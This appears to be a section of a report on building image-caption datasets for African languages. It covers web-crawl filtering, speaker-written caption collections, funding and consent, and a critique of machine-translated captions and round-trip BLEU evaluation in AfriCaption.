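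Futeral and colleagues give some information by language size for two of the filters. They found more duplicates in low-resource languages than in large ones. Removing duplicates loses little, because one copy stays, but the duplicates mean that raw page counts overstate how much text these languages have. The toxic-word lists removed 0.64% of documents in languages with fewer than 50,000 documents and 0.47% in the next group up, compared with 0.95% in the largest languages. All 27 African languages fall into one of the first two groups, so this filter can't explain much of the shortage.

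The filtering may still remove the wrong pages. The team read a sample of the English and French documents that the lists caught and found nothing toxic in at least four in ten. They didn't check the African-language lists. The adult-content pattern is in English and mostly caught English pages, but it could also catch a Zulu page on sexual health that borrows the English terms.

When the team tried to download the photos, nearly half were gone or otherwise unavailable. If the owner of a small site stops paying for hosting, the site's photos are lost even though Common Crawl still has the text. This probably happens often to small African sites, but that is a guess, and it happens to small sites everywhere.

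### Eight places out of 64

The image-text relevance filter is meant to remove adverts and other clutter. It uses a model that matches images with text, and the model's text encoder comes from NLLB, a translation model built by Meta.

A Yoruba page might have a paragraph about stirring flour into boiling water and a photo of someone stirring. The program draws 63 random photos from other Yoruba pages, adds the page's own photo, and ranks all 64 by cosine similarity with the paragraph. It keeps the paragraph if the page's own photo is in the top eight. To decide whether to keep the photo, it runs the test in the other direction, ranking the paragraph against 63 other Yoruba paragraphs of similar length. If a page has several paragraphs and photos, each paragraph only has to pass with one photo, and each photo with one paragraph.

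Ranking is a sensible choice for small languages because it avoids the fixed cut-off that threw out the accurate Yoruba caption in the earlier amala example. The competing paragraphs are also in Yoruba, so a penalty that applies equally to all of them does not change their order. Ranking works poorly, however, when the model's Yoruba is so poor that the order is close to random.

In that case, the page's own photo is equally likely to land in any of the 64 places, so it reaches the top eight 12.5% of the time. With n photos, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.875ⁿ, which rises with each extra photo.

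| Photos on the page | Chance that a paragraph passes by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 23.4% |
| 4 | 41.4% |
| 8 | 65.6% |

These figures hold only if each photo passes or fails independently. Four pictures of the same brown dough will tend to pass or fail together, which brings the chance back down towards 12.5%.

On the recipe page, fewer than four of the nine Yoruba paragraphs would survive, and some of those could be adverts, because chance is as likely to keep an advert as a relevant paragraph. The model handles English well, and if English paragraphs are lost at the average rate of 35%, about four of the six remain. The photos are very likely to be kept, because each can match any of the fifteen paragraphs and would pass by chance 87% of the time. This is probably part of why the filter removed 35% of text blocks but only 10% of images.

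The page is now about half English. Futeral and colleagues then reran OpenLID because they had noticed that the filter changed the main language of some documents. The recipe page could easily end up classified as an English document, with a few remaining Yoruba paragraphs and all of its photos.

That is the worst case, and how close the model comes to it in Yoruba or Twi is unknown. NLLB covers every language in mOSCAR, so the results for the larger African languages should be well above chance. African-language documents in the finished dataset average 4.2 images each and English ones 4.0, but this doesn't show that the model works well in African languages, because photos pass so easily that a weak model would produce similar averages.

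### Adding African sites to the crawl

These filters affect only pages that the crawler has found, so the Pretoria group ran a campaign to add African sites to Common Crawl's seed list. The campaign's 85 contributors, in 19 countries, chose 700 seed addresses in 34 languages.

In its late-2025 crawl, Common Crawl collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, which Data Science for Social Impact describes as a 38-fold expansion in African domains. The number of African-language pages rose by 343,000, and their share reached its highest level so far. Setswana pages increased by 279% from the previous crawl, Sango pages by 259% and Luganda pages by 160%.

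If the total is now about 1.3 million pages, it has grown by about a third from just under a million, or by 490 pages for every seed address. That is a large gain from 700 links, but the campaign may not have caused it. The group compared one crawl with the previous one, each crawl visits a different selection of pages, and Common Crawl was also adding other seeds at the time. By September 2025, Vaughan had counted more than 4,700 addresses in languages other than English, from 67 volunteers. Still, increases of over 200% in languages as different as Setswana and Sango look like more than monthly variation.

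The official count may also miss some of the campaign's results. CLD2 finds only 28 African languages in the archive, so if all 34 of the campaign's languages are African, at least six can't appear in the statistics, even if the crawler collects their pages.

More crawling also brings in more junk. The group shortlisted 892,000 pages from the enlarged crawl and kept only those that AfroLID and GlotLID both identified as the same African language. That left 109,062 pages, or 12%. Requiring two detectors to agree makes sense because AfroLID tends to label other text as African languages, but it also discards some genuine text. If each detector recognised 90% of the real African-language pages and their mistakes were unrelated, 81% would pass both. The loss would be much greater for languages that the detectors handle badly.

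There is no breakdown of the 783,000 rejected pages, so nobody can say how many were English, French or gibberish and how many were African-language pages that one detector misidentified. The group calls the remaining pages confirmed, but they were confirmed by software. If most of the rejected pages were correctly rejected, and the shortlist came from Common Crawl's own labels, then the 0.057% figure is itself too high.

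The 109,062 pages are a small part of what the group has gathered. It pooled 26.6 million documents, then removed short documents and exact duplicates, which left 16.5 million documents in 256 languages, with 18.6 billion tokens. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of that, and 173 of the languages have under a million tokens each.

All of it is text, but the group records where each document came from, so someone building an image-text dataset could go back to the original pages for the photos. At mOSCAR's success rate, they would find a little over half of them.

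## Captions and images collected from speakers

A team can collect Yoruba captions by showing photos to Yoruba speakers and asking them to describe what they see, instead of searching the web. Because the team chose the writers, it knows which language the text is in and needs no language detector. Speakers can also caption photos that have no Yoruba description on the web. However, someone has to recruit and pay the writers and check their captions, and the existing collections for African languages are small.

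### Choosing the photos

The photos limit what people can write about. For example, someone asked to caption a photo of skiers in Yoruba will write about snow. Many teams use pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, because photographers there can license their work for others to reuse.

For *Crossmodal-3600*, a captioning test in 36 languages, Google researchers Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022) picked 100 photos per language and tried to choose ones taken where the language is spoken, using the GPS coordinates stored in the image files. Their program started with the languages that had the fewest available photos, so that languages with plenty could not use up the scarce ones. Where a region had too few, the program looked in the wider country, then the continent, then anywhere. It found 100 suitable photos for Swahili. Hindi got none from its own region, because the program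 had already assigned those photos to Bengali and Telugu.

A photo taken in East Africa may still show what a visitor found interesting. The paper's sample photo for Swahili has a title in English and Swedish, so a tourist may well have taken it. Speakers could supply their own photos, which would show more school kitchens and market stalls, but this takes longer, and everyone recognisable in the photos has to agree.

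### Finding the writers

Thapliyal and colleagues paid professional annotators. They preferred native speakers but accepted fluent ones, and for low-resource languages these were usually linguists with advanced knowledge of the language. All annotators had to be proficient in English because the instructions were in English, which rules out many of the people who use Swahili most.

For *The Thiomi Dataset*, Mutisya, Mugane and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 100 people through universities, community language organisations and emigrant networks. Contributors used a phone browser that worked even on a patchy connection, which matters in East Africa, where far more people go online by phone than by computer. Recruiting through universities tends to underrepresent rural varieties, and Mutisya and colleagues acknowledge that they collected too few.

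### Writing and recording

The easiest way to get a Swahili caption is to have someone translate an English one, but the translation often keeps the English word order and choice of details. Thapliyal and colleagues wanted captions in the same plain style in every language, without these traces of English, so they divided the work into two parts.

Annotators first saw 15 photos with English captions written by a captioning model and rated each caption on a five-level quality scale, which taught them what a good caption should look like. They then saw the same photos one at a time, without the English, and wrote a caption for each in their own language. The team chose 15 photos because that was enough to make people forget the exact English wording. For one photo of cars in a museum, a Spanish writer mentioned the number 42 and a Thai writer mentioned convertibles, neither of which was in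 the English captions.

For languages that are mainly spoken, it can make more sense to record people and have someone else write down what they said. Mutisya and colleagues did this alongside translation, partly because Maasai, Kipsigis and Fulani have competing spellings. Recordings also capture dialect and casual speech. The transcriber still has to choose spellings, and the team's Kikuyu, Luo, Kipsigis and Maasai transcripts leave out tone marks.

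### Checking the work

Mutisya and colleagues automatically checked every sentence for length and valid characters, then had at least one other speaker review it. They had experts review a random 10% of the sentences that passed, then combined the results.

Speakers acting as peer reviewers approved 89,504 sentences in Kamba, a Kenyan language, but experts passed only 75.2% of the sample they checked. If the other 90% are similar, the dataset has about 20,000 Kamba sentences that experts would reject (89,504 × 0.9 × 0.248). Some of the faults may be minor, since the experts also checked spelling and formality. The peer reviewers agreed closely with each other, scoring above 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so they probably missed the same kinds of faults.

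Reviewers may also need to check for hidden machine translation. Brookings' *Closing the gap* describes data workers who resort to Google Translate to complete their tasks. A dataset built that way would look human-written but have many of the faults of a machine-translated one.

For *Crossmodal-3600*, the team ran trial rounds of 150 photos and clarified the instructions until few bad captions came back. The first six languages needed four or five rounds each, and later ones needed one or two. Annotators then rated a sample of 600 captions in each language. Swahili had the lowest share rated good or excellent, at 70%, compared with 77% for Greek, the next lowest, and 100% for Bengali. Of the remaining Swahili captions, about 172 were middling and eight were bad.

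The ranking may not mean much, because each language had its own raters and the Swahili raters may have been stricter. But if more than a quarter of the Swahili reference captions are only passable, a test that compares models' captions with them will be somewhat less reliable.

### Datasets with photos

*Crossmodal-3600* contains 7,046 Swahili captions, about two for each of its 3,600 photos. *AFRICAPTION* wrongly lists it in a comparison table as having no African language. Swahili is its only African language, and only about 200 of the Swahili captions describe the 100 photos chosen for Swahili-speaking areas. The rest describe places like Peru and Shanghai. The dataset is for testing models and is too small to train one.

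Hausa has a larger set, *Hausa Visual Genome*, from ÚFAL, a language technology institute in Prague. Its short English captions come from an existing photo collection whose images were not chosen with Hausa speakers in mind. The team translated the captions into Hausa by machine and had people correct them while looking at the photos, which can show, for example, whether "court" means a tennis court or a law court. There are 29,000 captions for training and 2,600 for development and testing, and the record for *Hausa Visual Genome 1.0* lists another 1,400 as a harder test. The main purpose is to train and test English-to-Hausa translation with pictures as context.

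For BIG-C, published in 2023, Claytone Sikasote and colleagues showed photos to pairs of Bemba speakers in Zambia, recorded their conversations, transcribed the speech and translated it into English. The dataset has more than 92,000 sentences and 180 hours of audio, which is a lot for a language with 582 documents in mOSCAR. The photos came from an English captioning dataset of Flickr images. The sentences are less useful as captions than as training data for speech recognition, translation and dialogue, because people in conversation ask questions, agree and change the subject.

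The Bloom Library datasets, which Colin Leong and colleagues released in 2022, cover by far the most languages, 363 from around the world, including many in Africa. They pair each picture with the text on its page in simple picture books that people made with Bloom, a free program from SIL, a Christian organisation that works on minority languages. The researchers meant the datasets for captioning, storytelling, speech and language modelling. They include languages as small as Bisu, which has about 700 speakers in Southeast Asia.

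Picture books are limited as training data because many of the languages have only a few, and the same story often appears in many languages with the same drawings. The text also tells a story, so it may not describe the drawing. A page showing a goat might read "But Musa was not afraid." A model that learned from many such pages would be good at children's stories but poor at describing a phone photo of a rash or a maize leaf.

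AfriAya is the newest of the photo datasets and the most clearly designed around African life. Cohere Labs, the research arm of a Canadian AI company, announced it in December 2025, and it covers 13 African languages. Slator's *Cohere Labs Launches Vision-Language Dataset for African Languages* describes its image-text pairs, which show African surroundings, objects and everyday scenes and are meant for captioning, visual question answering and assistants. Two Ugandan engineers, Kato Steven Mubiru and Bronson Bakunga, led the work. Mubiru told Slator that existing models often misidentify local foods and clothing.

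The team had trouble finding enough volunteers, so language models did the initial checks and native speakers made the culturally sensitive corrections. This saves money, but the speakers may not see errors that the models don't flag. The article doesn't include the number of images. A second version should cover 25 languages and provide data for fine-tuning (further training) Aya Vision, Cohere's vision-language model.

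### Datasets called multimodal, and datasets called speech

Thiomi, a ten-language dataset with "multimodal" in its title, contains text and audio but no images. As of March 2026, it had 601,409 approved sentences and 385,733 recordings. The table of totals has no row for Swahili, so the sentences are in nine languages. All but three of the recordings are in Kikuyu, Luo, Somali, Kimeru or Kamba.

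Mutisya and colleagues also report speech-recognition error rates for Fulani, Maasai and Kipsigis that are hard to explain, because their table shows no recordings in any of the three languages. The text could still improve a vision-language model's Kikuyu, but it can't teach the model what things look like.

Some of the largest collections of image descriptions by African speakers are filed as speech data. Each item in *Afrivoice*, from the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, is a photo with a recording of someone describing it. The collection covers Shona, Lingala, Fulani, Malagasy, Wolof and Somali, with more than 500 hours in each language and 3,201 hours in total. About 613 of those hours are transcribed, which provides image-text pairs. If a typical description lasts 20 seconds, that makes about 110,000 written descriptions, or 18,000 per language on average, more than twice the number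 of Swahili captions in *Crossmodal-3600*. However, many may describe the same photos.

Google collected its speech dataset WAXAL in a similar way. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* says that, to get natural speech, the company asked people to describe pictures in their own languages. Mutisya and colleagues report that the dataset covers 24 languages and has about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech. Anyone who makes such a collection could also produce an image-captioning dataset with little extra work, provided that they can legally share the pictures and keep each recording linked to the right one.

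| Dataset | African languages | Size | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossmodal-3600 (2022) | Swahili | 7,046 Swahili captions | 3,600 photos from around the world |
| Bloom Library (2022) | Many of its 363 languages | Often a few books per language | Picture-book illustrations |
| Hausa Visual Genome (2022) | Hausa | About 33,000 captions | Photos from an English dataset |
| BIG-C (2023) | Bemba | Over 92,000 sentences | Photos from an English dataset |
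| AfriAya (2025) | 13 | No image count at launch | African scenes and objects |
| Afrivoice | 6 | 3,201 hours, 613 transcribed | Photos that speakers describe |
| Thiomi (2026) | 10 | 601,409 sentences | None |

The Dutch researcher Emiel van Miltenburg listed the image-captioning datasets in languages other than English as of May 2024 and found only 23 languages. *Crossmodal-3600* raised the number somewhat. Van Miltenburg compared this with the roughly 500 languages that have an established place in institutions such as schools and government. His count evidently left out the Bloom Library, which would have pushed it past 300. The total therefore depends heavily on whether a picture book counts as a captioning dataset.

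Since then, AfriAya has added 13 African languages, and *AFRICAPTION* covers 20, with captions made largely by machine translation. Even if no language appeared in more than one dataset, these two and Afrivoice, which has six, would together cover 39 languages, about 2% of Africa's total.

### What it costs

*Crossmodal-3600* has 261,375 captions in all 36 languages together. LAION-5B has 2.32 billion pairs in English alone.

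If a caption takes a minute to write and half a minute to check, a million captions would take 25,000 hours, or about 13 people working full-time for a year. A modest grant could pay for that in one language. Matching the 46 million Swahili pairs that WebLI-100B probably holds would take about 600 people for a year, and matching LAION-5B's English pairs would take 30,000. Captions from speakers can't replace web data, but they can provide enough for a good test and for fine-tuning a model that already knows the language.

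Fundraising, recruitment and review add to the time. Techawk's *Lacuna Fund projects supporting NLP technologies across Africa set to receive funding* (2021) lists a grant to Sikasote at the University of Zambia for "Multimodal Datasets for Bemba". This grant probably funded BIG-C, which appeared two years later. African Next Voices, a large speech project with sites in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, also took two years, according to NTU Singapore (2025). The Gates Foundation paid for most of it, and Meta contributed.

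The largest recent funding round was LINGUA Africa, which the Gates Foundation, Microsoft, Google's charity Google.org and the Masakhane African Languages Hub ran in 2026. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the 26 winning projects, which cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Projects that mainly create data had a suggested limit of $50,000 in cash and $50,000 in computing credits. Projects that applied language technology in a field such as health or farming could ask for up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in credits.

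If a finished caption costs $0.50 (a guess, since wages vary widely), $50,000 would pay for 100,000 captions, more than 14 times as many as *Crossmodal-3600* has in Swahili.

Very little of the round went to images. Half of the 26 project titles mention speech or voice, and only one, AgroLingua Africa, mentions vision-language work. It is based at MBZUAI, the university behind *Afri-MCQA*, and plans to give farming advice in ten languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Luganda. The emphasis on speech makes sense for languages that are mainly spoken, but the gap in image data will close more slowly than the size of the round suggests unless the speech projects use pictures as prompts and release those pictures.

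The Masakhane African Languages Hub reports more than 800 applications in *Announcement Successful Applicants*, so about 3% succeeded. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) adds that 85% of the applications came from Africa. Some were surely weak, but a shortage of people who want to do this work can't be the main problem.

The round was also cheap. Cash awards would have totalled $6.5 million if every winner had received $250,000, but the real figure is probably well below that because some projects received only computing credits. According to an opinion piece in International Policy Digest, India's Bhashini programme spent $6–7 million on datasets for 22 languages, or around $300,000 per language. LINGUA Africa is providing at most $130,000 in cash per language, and some of that pays for apps.

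More funding for image datasets may be coming. In January 2026, the Masakhane hub asked for proposals for image, text and speech datasets in 40 African languages (TechAfrica News, 2026). A few foundations and technology companies, mostly American, fund most of these projects, so much of the work could stop if one or two of them changed priorities.

Malawi is trying a cheaper approach: licensing material that already exists. The World Bank, with Gates Foundation money, chose the country to pilot a collection in Chichewa, which more than 20 million people speak. The team has gathered about 7,000 hours of radio recordings, according to The Nation's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project*. At 100 words a minute, that would be 42 million words once transcribed. ITWeb Africa's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models* describes further material from government archives and the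 media, for chatbots that will serve small farmers and health workers.

The project's plans cover text and voice but not pictures. This looks like a missed opportunity, because the project already works with publishers and media houses, and newspapers print photos with captions. The team would need separate permission for the photos, since newspapers often don't own the rights to all the pictures they print.

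### Consent and pay

The photographer, the person pictured and the speaker who wrote the caption can all have a claim on a captioned photo. A Flickr licence covers only the photographer's copyright. A trader photographed by a tourist at a market in Mombasa probably doesn't know that the picture is on Flickr, let alone in a training set.

Voice recordings add a risk because a voice can identify the speaker. All of Thiomi's contributors gave informed consent, and the public files replace their names with codes. Mutisya and colleagues warn that speech recognition could still help a government listen in on speakers of minority languages. Contributors also can't easily withdraw their consent. The dataset is under a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence for free reuse, and its owner can't revoke it for people who already have a copy.

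Pay varies widely. Brookings describes low wages and poor conditions among data workers generally, and cites an estimate that workers in the global South earn 87% to 95% less than those in the North for equally skilled work. Thiomi pays at or above local rates, but only for contributions that reviewers approve. By March 2026, contributors had translated 21,024 Kipsigis sentences and reviewers had approved only 3,007, because the review process was still getting started. Translators can therefore wait a long time to be paid for work they have finished.

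### Who profits from an open dataset

Thiomi's licence, like that of *Crossmodal-3600*, allows commercial use by anyone who credits the source. A foreign company could therefore train a Kikuyu assistant on Thiomi and sell it in Kenya without owing anything more to the translators, who received a one-time payment. This is the main objection to open release, and speakers of some of these languages have already seen outsiders profit from their land and labour.

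Google says its African partners keep ownership of the WAXAL data they collected, but the data is under an open licence, so the partners have already given everyone permission to use it. The owners are also institutions, so the people who described the pictures have no more say than before.

Some researchers want companies to pay for data. One scheme, designed around an isiXhosa speech dataset, uses licence income to collect more data. Malawi's project is a data trust, a body that holds data and decides who may use it. MUBAS's *Innovative Discussion on AI and Language Access in Malawi* (2025) mentions plans to protect intellectual property and keep the collection under national control. These plans would protect publishers and give the state a say, but they would do less for a farmer who phoned a radio programme years ago and whose voice is now in the 7,000 hours of recordings. Portulans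 Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* describes a project that aims to give speakers control over recordings they make when reporting emergencies.

One argument against restrictive data licences is that they keep languages out of models. A company that trains on thousands of datasets will usually skip one that needs a negotiation, and it loses very little by leaving out Bemba. Bemba speakers then get a worse model and no money. A ban on commercial use also hurts local start-ups, which can't afford lawyers to find out whether they may use a model trained on the data, while large firms may get by with data scraped from the web.

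The case for paying speakers fairly up front and releasing the data under an open licence is strongest for ordinary captions of ordinary photos. A single caption has almost no market value, while the lack of data harms every speaker, so this seems a better deal than a fee that nobody may ever pay. The case is weaker for voices, identifiable faces, and images of ceremonies or medical conditions, where people have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to money. It also weakens as a language becomes worth more to companies. A firm that wants Hausa speakers as customers might well pay for good data, so Hausa speakers have more to gain by holding out than Bemba speakers do.

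Most of the funders have chosen open licensing. Microsoft and its partners expect every LINGUA Africa project to contribute openly licensed resources. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including Google, OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic and Masakhane, set a five-year goal of making AI usable for 3.4 billion people in their own languages. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists shared data under open licences among the aims, alongside privacy, consent and data sovereignty, meaning a community's or country's control over its own data. The signatories have given themselves a year to settle the coalition's governance. They will have to decide what to do when a community uses its control to refuse an open licence.

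## Captions made by machine translation

Recruiting and paying caption writers takes months, but translation software can turn 8,000 English captions into Ewe or Kimbundu in a few hours. *AFRICAPTION*, posted in 2025 and published in March 2026, describes the broadest attempt to do this for African languages. Researchers from the research group ML Collective and universities in Ghana and Nigeria machine-translated captions into 20 languages and trained a captioning model on them.

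### Choosing, translating and filtering

The images come from Flickr8k, an English dataset of about 8,000 photos with five human-written captions each. To select one caption per photo, the team embedded every caption, computed the cosine similarity between all the pairs for a photo, and kept the caption with the highest score, presumably the one closest to the other four. If four people wrote that a dog was running on a beach and a fifth wrote that a greyhound was chasing a gull, the rule would drop the fifth caption. Typical captions are easier to translate, but the rule discards the most specific descriptions.

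The team translated the captions with NLLB-200 and the older M2M-100, both free models from Meta, and with Microsoft's commercial Azure Translate. When more than one system covered a language, the team kept the translations with the highest cosine similarity. If a newer system later scores higher, its translations replace the old ones.

The paper gives two accounts of what this score compares. In one, LaBSE, a Google model that makes embeddings for sentences in many languages, compares the translation directly with the English caption. In the other, NLLB translates the translation back into English, and another model compares the result with the original caption. The team read a sample of translations and found that the ones adequately describing the photo scored above 0.53. They kept only captions that scored between 0.53 and 0.98. The paper doesn't explain the upper limit, which is probably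 meant to remove captions that the software left in English. If the score came from back-translation, the limit would also remove simple captions that came back unchanged.

The filter seems to have removed a much larger share of captions in some languages than in others. Caption counts for each language have not been published, but token counts have. Yoruba has 172,016 tokens and Kabyle, a language of Algeria, has 2,250. If all 8,000 Yoruba captions survived and Kabyle captions are about as long, only a little over 100 Kabyle captions are left.

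Six languages (Yoruba, Igbo, Amharic, Afrikaans, Hausa and Kinyarwanda) hold 77% of the tokens. They are also the only six of the 20 on LaBSE's list of training languages, which probably helps explain their large share. Without Kabyle in its training data, LaBSE can't reliably place a Kabyle sentence near its English equivalent, so even a good Kabyle caption would tend to score below 0.53 and be removed. Luganda and Bemba kept a fair amount of text. The other 12 languages probably have at most about 1,500 captions each, and several have only a few hundred.

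### How BLEU scores a round trip

The team also used back-translation to measure quality. NLLB translated the captions from English into each language and back, and the paper reports how closely the result matched the original English. Back-translation is popular for low-resource languages because nobody has to read them to check the translations. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses it because language models compare two English texts reliably but judge text in low-resource languages inconsistently.

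The paper's measure is BLEU, a word-overlap score from 2002. It calculates what fraction of the single words in the returned text also occur in the original, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four fractions, reduced by a penalty if the returned text is too short. A word counts only as many times as it occurs in the original, so repeating "dog" doesn't raise the score. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, though many researchers multiply it by 100.

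Suppose the original caption is "two dogs run across the grass near a lake".

| Returned caption | Words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two dogs run across the grass **by** a lake | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.66 |
| two **cats** run across the grass near a lake | 8/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 0.75 |

The caption with the wrong animal scores higher because "cats" is near the start and breaks fewer runs of words than "by" does. BLEU does not weight mistakes by how much they matter. In *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) note that earlier researchers found that round-trip BLEU scores were a poor guide to translation quality. Moon, Cho and Park got much better results by comparing embeddings.

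### The strange case of Kabyle

In the round-trip test, Kabyle scored 0.86, the best of the 20 languages. Afrikaans, which should be among the easiest to translate because it is close to Dutch, scored 0.37. A second table in the paper, also of BLEU scores, nearly reverses this ranking. The scores below are on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Language | Tokens in the dataset | Round-trip BLEU | BLEU in the second table |
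|---|---|---|---|
| Kabyle | 2,250 | 85.7 | 0.5 |
| Amharic | 148,517 | 63.1 | 41.0 |
| Kinyarwanda | 120,542 | 59.8 | 18.3 |
| Dyula | 2,021 | 56.5 | 0.7 |
| Igbo | 152,722 | 49.5 | 39.4 |
| Yoruba | 172,016 | 44.6 | 34.9 |
| Hausa | 127,429 | 44.3 | 22.2 |
| Ewe | 4,734 | 38.9 | 1.1 |
| Afrikaans | 135,336 | 36.9 | 71.1 |

The paper never discusses the second table, whose heading mentions "translation quality" without naming the text the translations were compared with. The scores offer a clue. Eight languages score 18 or more, and the other 12 score under 5. Microsoft's *Introducing 13 New African Languages* (2023) lists six of the eight as additions to the company's translator, and the other two, Afrikaans and Amharic, were already available there. None of the 12 low-scoring languages is in the announcement.

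So the second table most likely measures how far Azure's translations agree with NLLB's. Azure did not support Kabyle, so the NLLB caption would have been compared with something else, perhaps the untranslated English, which shares almost no words with Kabyle. If so, the score of 0.5 doesn't show that the Kabyle captions are bad, and the only published evidence of their quality is the round-trip translation.

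That evidence is weak, as the case of Dyula, a language of Côte d'Ivoire, Burkina Faso and Mali, suggests. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) compared NLLB's translations with human ones, using a score based on shared runs of letters and words. English-to-Dyula translations scored 18 out of 100, while English-to-Russian translations scored 49. Yet in AfriCaption, Dyula ranks fourth on round-trip translation, ahead of Yoruba. Captions are simpler than the news, chat and medical sentences in that paper, but it is hard to believe that NLLB writes better Dyula than Yoruba.

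### How a bad translation comes back well

Checking a translation by translating it back into English can reward words that were never translated. If the software leaves an English word in the Kabyle sentence, the word stays there in the translation back, and BLEU counts a match. Automatic scorers that look at the translation itself can also reward untranslated text. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports a test in which one such scorer gave untranslated text 0.126 and genuine translations 0.114. The paper suggests running language identification on the output, which would take very little work. *AFRICAPTION* mentions no such step.

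Copying may explain Kabyle's 0.86. If most real Kabyle scored below LaBSE's cut-off, the captions that were kept may be the ones with the most English in them, which would then come back almost unchanged. Nobody has published a check of this explanation.

A word-for-word translation can also match the original exactly when it is translated back. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on manuals for farm machinery, cites an early study in which this happened with the idiom "tit for tat". It also warns that the system translating the text back can infer what the original probably meant, which hides the error. A likely example in AfriCaption is "taking a swing", which the software translated into Igbo as *ewere swing*, leaving the noun in English. Translating this back would probably produce "taking a swing" again, but 41% of the Igbo raters called the translation poor.

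A round-trip check is more likely to miss translation errors when the same model translates in both directions, because the model may undo its own mistakes on the way back. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) found lower round-trip scores for Ladin, a small language of the Italian Alps, when a different model did the return translation. AfriCaption's check used NLLB in both directions.

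Attia and Fikri saw the problem during training. They rewarded NLLB when text translated from English into Central Aymara, a South American language, and back was close to the original. With one automatic scorer, the round-trip scores rose while the Aymara translations got much worse. With simpler scores based on shared words and letters, both improved.

Some researchers still defend round-trip translation as a way to evaluate machine translation. In *Rethinking Round-trip Translation for Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022) attribute much of its bad reputation to older systems that copied words they couldn't translate, and find that it works well for modern ones. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that round-trip scores ranked six large open models almost exactly as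 users did, with a correlation of 0.94. That comparison covered seven languages, including Chinese, French and Russian, but no African languages.

Another reason the defence fits AfriCaption badly is that its pipeline accepts or rejects captions one at a time. According to *INVAR-Agri*, round-trip scores can track human opinion well when used to compare whole translation systems, but they track it weakly for single sentences.

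### What speakers made of the captions

Native speakers rated some of the translations in four languages, from 1 (completely wrong) to 10 (perfect). The team received 102 responses for Yoruba, 38 for Igbo, 37 for Hausa and two for Ewe. Each response seems to represent one person, because the paper mentions two Ewe evaluators who disagreed about many captions.

Yoruba had the best ratings, with more than half at 8 or higher and about 18% at 4 or lower. Hausa had the worst, with about 35% at 4 or lower. Igbo's ratings were mixed, with a third at 9 or 10 and a fifth at 3 or lower. The round-trip translation scores did not show the difference between Yoruba (44.6) and Hausa (44.3), and Igbo scored higher than both on that measure.

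Hausa raters gave the caption "Women walking down the street" an average score of 8.6, but gave "Three people participate in rock climbing" only 4.4. In another Hausa caption, "kayaks" became *teku*, which means "sea", so a reader would picture a different scene.

The ratings may be too high, because raters saw the English caption beside the translation and already knew what it was supposed to mean. The paper's example of a success is the translation of "red-seated swing" as *ìyípadà ìjókòó pupa*, which 78% of the Yoruba raters called excellent. But *ìyípadà* ordinarily means "change", as in a swing of opinion, so someone who saw only the Yoruba might not think of a playground. Showing raters the photo and the translation without the English would have been safer.

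Yoruba was also the only one of the four languages with some captions translated by Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft had offered Hausa and Igbo translation since 2023, but the captions in those languages came from NLLB. If back-translation was used to choose between the systems, and NLLB did the back-translating, the choice may have favoured NLLB's own translations.

The other 16 languages, including Kabyle, have no human ratings.

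### A captioning model trained on the translations

The team built its captioning model from parts of two already trained models. A new layer connects the image half of SigLIP, a Google model that matches pictures with text, to the half of NLLB that writes text. The combined model has 0.5 billion parameters, which is small for a vision-language model, and one mid-range graphics card was enough to train it. The team first trained only the new layer and the last layer of the image half for 40 passes through the data, then trained the whole model for 30 more.

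Its BLEU scores are too high to take at face value. Hausa reached 0.86, Igbo 0.85, Afrikaans 0.84 and Yoruba 0.82, but two people who caption the same photo seldom choose the same words in the same order. Hausa also scored 8.5 on CIDEr, a metric designed for captions, on which strong English captioning models usually score below 2.

The most likely explanation is that the model had already trained on many of the photos used to score it. The paper describes no separate set of test photos, and its sample captions look memorised. For one photo, the Yoruba reference caption describes a woman with a backpack sitting on a large rock and looking down over the mountains. The model's caption also describes a woman with a backpack sitting on a large rock, but looking up at the mountain. A model would be unlikely to mention the same details in the same order for a photo it had not seen before.

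A Hausa sample shows how the model picks up the translator's errors. In the reference caption, two women *sun kwana* (spent the night) on the grass. The English caption probably described women lying on the grass, for which the Hausa verb is *kwanta*. The model also generated *sun kwana*.

The model scored far higher than Pangea, an open-weight multilingual model, on Amharic and Igbo, the two languages they share. Pangea scored almost zero, which shows only that its wording differed from the machine translations. Its captions may still have described the photos correctly.

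Differences between languages are more informative because they closely follow the amount of text. The six languages with the most tokens scored 0.78 or higher, and none of the others scored above 0.52. Kabyle, which did best in round-trip translation, came last with 0.10.

### What stays English after a perfect translation

Better software would fix *teku*, but it wouldn't change the photos. The compilers of Flickr8k picked them by hand from six Flickr groups to show a variety of events, and mostly avoided famous people and places, according to *Using Deep Learning to Generate Semantically Correct Hindi Captions* (2026). The photos usually show people or animals doing something, according to *YFACC* (2022), which recorded Yoruba captions for them. They include kayaks, rock climbers and dogs on leashes, but probably not a plate of amala.

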